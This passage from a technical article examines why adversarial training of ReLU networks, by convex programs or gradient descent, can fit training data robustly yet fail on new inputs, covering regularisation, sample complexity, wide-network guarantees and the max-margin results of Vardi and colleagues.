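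where $C$ is the class of networks that the training method searches. A convex solver removes only the optimisation part. The robust activation constraints make $C$ smaller, which can increase the representation part, as in the example of the nine points on and inside a circle.

The generalisation part can be large. In the test of birds against ships, ordinary convex training reached an objective of 0.0069 on 600 images. Every misclassified image adds at least 1/600 to the objective, so the network misclassified at most four training images, yet it misclassified 19% of the test images. One cannot split the failures under attack in the same way, because Bai and colleagues do not report robust accuracy on the training images. That accuracy would be easy to measure for the convex network, because FGSM is exact on its training images.

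### From training boxes to test boxes

Suppose a test input lies at max-norm distance $t$ from a training input with the same label, and the robust loss at the training input is below 1. The network is then correct throughout the box of radius $\epsilon$ around the training input. If $t<\epsilon$, this box contains a box of radius $\epsilon-t$ around the test input, so the network is correct there too. Otherwise, the guarantee does not extend to any box around the test input.

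For images, $t$ is probably almost always larger than $\epsilon$. In *Over-parameterized Adversarial Training*, Zhang, Plevrakis and colleagues (2020) measured the distance from each of 500 random CIFAR-10 training images to its nearest neighbour and found very few close pairs. This separation makes the training images easier to fit robustly, but it also means a typical test image lies outside every training box, so hidden units can switch within $\epsilon$ of it.

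### Nearly exact and partial optimisation on MNIST

A lower training objective can come with much worse test accuracy, even without an attacker. Bai and colleagues trained networks to distinguish the digits 2 and 8, using 11,809 MNIST images and 24 activation patterns. The table shows averages over five runs.

| Loss | Method | Training objective | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared | Back-propagation | 422.4 | 98.86% |
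| Squared | ADMM, 10 rounds | 223.2 | 98.90% |
| Squared | Interior-point solver | 1.146 | 70.99% |
| Cross-entropy | Back-propagation | 437.6 | 98.91% |
| Cross-entropy | ADMM, 34 rounds | 310.3 | 98.89% |
| Cross-entropy | Interior-point solver | 1.007 | 98.21% |

With the squared loss, the nearly exact solution lost 28 points of accuracy. The regularisation was very weak because Bai and colleagues set $\beta=0.001$ but summed the loss over all the images instead of averaging it. An error of 1 on a single image adds 0.5 to the objective, so removing it is worthwhile even if it adds up to 500 units of weight norm. Dividing the objective by the number of images turns $\beta$ into about $8.5\times10^{-8}$, roughly a thousandth of the value in the test of birds against ships.

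Stopping ADMM early supplied some of the missing regularisation. If all its variables start at zero, the first round minimises

$$\tfrac12\|Fu-y\|_2^2+\tfrac\rho2\bigl(\|u\|_2^2+\|Gu\|_2^2\bigr),\qquad\rho=0.1 ,$$

which is least squares with a penalty on the squared size of the weights and of the units' weighted sums. Later rounds gradually undo this penalty. To see how, take a single weight $u$ with the loss $\tfrac12(fu-y)^2$, and ignore $\beta$ and the activation constraints. Each round then multiplies the remaining error in $u$ by $\rho/(f^2+\rho)$. If $f^2=10$, one round removes 99% of the error. If $f^2=0.001$, ten rounds remove less than 10% of it. Ten rounds therefore fit whatever is strong in the data and barely begin on the details that need large weights. The interior-point solver fits both.

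With cross-entropy, the nearly exact solution lost less than one point, although its objective was just as low, so a low objective alone does not ruin a classifier. The squared loss penalizes an output above its target as much as one below it, so the solver has to hit 11,809 targets exactly, whereas cross-entropy only requires large margins. The number of weights may also matter, because least-squares fits often do worst on new data when they have just enough freedom to match every label. Here the predictions depend on the 24 differences $v_i-w_i$, which contain 18,816 numbers, not many more than there are labels.

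Bai and colleagues saw a similar failure using 20 patterns and 1,000 images of 100 pixels each. All five nearly exact solutions had low test accuracy. They suggest that 20 linear classifiers may be too few to approximate the true classes. But ADMM did better with the same number of patterns, so having too few patterns can't fully explain the failure.

Their tests on the mammography data point to regularisation more directly. When they trained only the output weights, adding random hidden units lowered the training loss in every case. With $\beta=10^{-4}$, test accuracy rose and then fell as the number of units grew, but with $\beta=10^{-2}$ it generally kept rising. On the same data, ADMM reached higher test accuracy than the nearly exact solution within five rounds and was still two to four points higher after 80.

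Early stopping and weight decay can thus have much the same effect, but early stopping makes the result depend on the solver. The main attraction of a convex program is that its solution doesn't. Someone who wants to keep that advantage should instead choose the weight decay strength $\beta$ by accuracy on separate validation data, measured under attack if the goal is robustness.

### Robust accuracy can need more data

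Exact adversarial training can also fail on new inputs because there are too few training examples. In one example, each input has 10,000 coordinates, each equal to the label, $+1$ or $-1$, plus independent Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 5. The attacker may change every coordinate by up to 0.5. A classifier that adds up the coordinates is almost perfect even under attack, because the attacker can only reduce its average margin from 10,000 to 5,000, which is still ten times the standard deviation of the noise in the sum.

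Now train a linear classifier on one example $(x,y)$, with the robust hinge loss and very weak weight decay. The global optimum is the shortest $w$ with

$$y\,w\cdot x-0.5\,\|w\|_1\ge1 .$$

Moving each coordinate of $x$ towards zero by 0.5 (setting those smaller than 0.5 in absolute value to zero), multiplying by $y$ and rescaling gives a classifier with zero robust training loss. On new inputs, it is right more than 99.9% of the time without an attack and less than 0.1% of the time with one.

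Weights learned from one example mostly copy its noise. On a new input, the noise in different coordinates largely cancels, so it does little harm without an attack. But an attacker can exploit the absolute size of every weight, and those sizes do not cancel. Averaging ten examples, each multiplied by its label, cuts the noise in the weights by a factor of about three, and robust accuracy rises to about 99%.

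Averaging $n$ examples gives a robust classifier once $n$ exceeds about $0.64\,\epsilon^2\sigma^2$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise. One example is enough for ordinary accuracy until $\sigma$ reaches the order of $d^{1/4}$, so the number needed for robustness can grow like $\epsilon^2\sqrt d$ while one example still gives ordinary accuracy. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt et al., 2018) proves that no learning method can do much better in a model of this kind.

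Deep networks show a related problem, which Rice, Wong and Kolter called robust overfitting in 2020. In their PGD training runs, robust accuracy on test images peaked soon after the first cut in the learning rate and then fell, while the robust training loss kept falling. Stopping at the peak gave about as much robustness as most of the more elaborate training methods published by then. So optimising the robust loss better can reduce robustness on new inputs, just as optimising the squared loss better reduced accuracy on MNIST.

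*Convergence of Adversarial Training in Overparametrized Neural Networks* (Gao, Cai and colleagues, 2019) notes that extra network capacity lowers the robust training loss but has much less effect on robust accuracy on new data.

### Gradient training of very wide networks

Gradient-based adversarial training, like convex programs, can come with a guarantee for the robust training loss. Gao et al. and Zhang et al. prove that it reaches a low loss if the network is wide enough.

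In a very wide network, each hidden unit's weights need to change only slightly from their random starting values, so few units switch on or off. The network then behaves almost like a gated ReLU network whose gates are set by the starting weights, with an output nearly linear in the trained weights and a nearly convex loss. The sampled patterns in a convex program also fix which units are active, but only at the training points. Gates set by the starting weights do this at perturbed inputs too, so the proof needs no robust activation constraints.

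At each step, the attack picks a perturbation for every training point, and this fixes an almost convex loss for that step. Gradient descent on a changing sequence of convex losses does nearly as well on average as the best fixed choice of weights. No attack can cause more than the worst-case loss, so for a target $\eta$ and enough steps,

$$\text{average loss under the attack during training}\;\le\;\text{robust loss of any fixed network near the start}+\eta .$$

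This argument doesn't rely on Danskin's theorem, and it holds for any attack, even a weak one. But the left-hand side measures only the loss under that attack, so the guarantee is weak if the attack is. A network trained on FGSM examples is guaranteed a low loss only under FGSM and can still fail against PGD, as the one Mądry and colleagues trained did.

The bound is useful only if some network near the start has a low robust loss. Gao and colleagues prove that one exists under general assumptions, but in the case they work out in full, with squared ReLU activations, the required width grows exponentially with the number of input coordinates. Zhang and colleagues avoid this for ordinary ReLUs. They build the function

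$$f^*(x)=\sum_{i=1}^n y_i\,q(x_i\cdot x),$$

where $q$ is a polynomial of low degree that is close to 1 when $x$ is near $x_i$ and close to 0 when $x$ is near any other training point. They then show that a network near the start can approximate $f^*$.

Their theorem assumes inputs of length one, no weight decay, and training of the hidden weights only. It also assumes that any two training points are at least $\delta$ apart, with $\delta$ more than twice the attack radius $r$. The required width is polynomial in $d$ and in

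$$\Bigl(\frac n\eta\Bigr)^{1/\gamma},\qquad\gamma=\delta(\delta-2r).$$

For randomly placed points in high dimension, $\delta$ is about 1.22, and with $r=0.05$ the exponent $1/\gamma$ is only 0.73. If the closest pair is 0.3 apart, the exponent is about 17, and for 600 points and $\eta=0.1$ the expression is about $10^{63}$. So the theorem explains how training can succeed in principle, but it has little bearing on networks of practical size when the data has a few close pairs. It also guarantees a low loss only at some step of training, not necessarily the last, and only on the training points.

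### Ordinary training can prefer fragile networks

Without adversarial training, gradient methods can settle on a network that is easy to attack even when a robust one exists. *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks* (Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir, 2022) proves this for one-hidden-layer ReLU networks of any width. The proof covers gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps, on the logistic or exponential loss without weight decay.

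These losses never reach zero, so once the network classifies every training point correctly, its weights keep growing. Earlier work had shown that their direction converges to a stationary point of the max-margin problem

$$\min_{\theta}\tfrac12\|\theta\|_2^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad y_kf_\theta(x_k)\ge1\;\text{ for every }k,$$

where $\theta$ contains all the weights and offsets. A stationary point here means one that satisfies the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions, the usual first-order conditions for an optimum under constraints. For a linear classifier, solving this problem also maximises the distance from the boundary to the nearest training point (apart from the effect of penalising the offset). With a hidden layer, small weights and long distances can conflict.

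Vardi and colleagues take $n$ training points of length $\sqrt d$ that are nearly perpendicular to each other. One robust network for this data gives each point its own hidden unit, active only near that point. An attacker then needs a perturbation of length proportional to $\sqrt d$, which is about as much robustness as any classifier could have on such data. This network has about $nd$ weights. Gao and colleagues prove that an architecture of fixed depth needs that many, up to logarithmic factors, to fit every separated dataset robustly under every labelling. Ordinary fitting is possible with a number of weights proportional to $n$.

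But every stationary point of the max-margin problem is fragile. If both labels make up a fixed share of the data, a perturbation with a length of order $\sqrt{d/n}$ changes the network's answer at every training point. The attacker can use the same direction each time,

$$z\;\propto\;\sum_{i=1}^n y_ix_i ,$$

subtracting it from the positive points and adding it to the negative ones. Since $z$ depends only on the data, one perturbation works against every network that training might produce.

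The proof requires $n\le(d+1)/(3(p+1))$, where $p$ is the largest absolute inner product between two training points. This allows about $d/3$ perpendicular points but only on the order of $\sqrt d/\log d$ random ones. An extension allows more data if the points with margin exactly 1 satisfy this condition, but it guarantees the attack only for those points.

In experiments with up to $d^{1.5}$ random points, far more than the theorem allows, at least 92% of the points had margins within 10% of the smallest. A single short perturbation flipped the predictions for all of these points, and changing the width from 100 to 8,000 units made almost no difference. But the labels were random, so the networks could only memorise them. Vardi and colleagues also trained until the loss was below $10^{-30}$, much longer than anyone trains in practice.

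Their theorem covers only training points. Frei, Vardi and colleagues later studied clustered data and proved that gradient flow can produce two-layer networks that classify new inputs accurately but are vulnerable to small adversarial perturbations, even though robust networks exist for the same data.

### Would a global optimum avoid this?

With ordinary training, a global optimum need not be robust on unseen inputs. If the loss is the hinge loss and weight decay is weak enough, a global optimum has margins of at least 1 on the training data with the smallest possible weight norm. It therefore solves the max-margin problem and satisfies the KKT conditions, so the theorem of Vardi and colleagues also applies to it.

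One can calculate the global optimum exactly for an example from their paper. Take 100 perpendicular points in 100 dimensions, where point $i$ has the value 10 in coordinate $i$ and zero elsewhere. Half the points are positive and half negative. Vardi and colleagues compare two networks with one unit per point, which differ mainly in their offsets. The optimum needs just two units:

$$f(x)=\bigl(a\cdot x+\tfrac14\bigr)_+-\bigl(b\cdot x+\tfrac14\bigr)_+ .$$

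The entries of $a$ are 0.075 in the coordinates of the positive points and $-0.025$ in the others, and $b$ is the reverse. All margins are 1. The duality argument from ordinary training, with the multiplier $0.0122\beta$ at every point, proves that for $\beta\le0.8$ no network has a lower objective.

| Network | Weight decay | Euclidean distance to an output of zero |
|---|---|---|
| One unit per point, offset −1 | $102\beta$ | 5 |
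| One unit per point, no offset | $10\beta$ | 1.40 |
| Global optimum, two units | $1.22\beta$ | 1 |

The network with the lowest weight decay is the easiest to attack, and the worst perturbation lies along the direction $z$. Solving the ordinary training problem exactly therefore gives the least robust of the three networks. The birds-versus-ships test fits this pattern, since ordinary convex training reached a much lower objective than gradient training but produced a network that withstood PGD far less often.

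Changing to the robust hinge loss does protect the training points when $\beta$ is small. Suppose the attacker may move each point by up to 2.5. Doubling the output of the first network in the table gives it zero robust hinge loss and a weight decay of $204\beta$, so the optimal value of the adversarial training objective is at most $204\beta$. If $\beta$ is below about 0.00005, the robust loss at the optimum is below 1 at each of the 100 points, and no permitted attack on them can succeed. The same holds for the convex adversarial program, because every unit in the doubled network switches at a distance of 5 from every training point and so satisfies the robust constraints.

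However, this requires the right activation patterns, and random sampling will not find them. At a radius of 2.5, the constraints permit a unit only if the convex hulls of its active and inactive points are at least 5 apart. With $k$ of the 100 points active, the gap is $100/\sqrt{k(100-k)}$, which is 2 for an even split and reaches 5 only if at most four points are active or at most four are inactive. A random weight vector usually activates about half the points, and its chance of producing a usable pattern is less than one in a trillion. Even with the pattern "active on every point" added by hand, the best network the sampled program can find outputs zero everywhere. One would have to choose the patterns deliberately, for instance by giving each training point its own unit.

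That choice would protect the training points but little else. At a randomly chosen new input of the same length, the robust network's units are almost certainly all inactive, so it outputs zero and predicts neither label.
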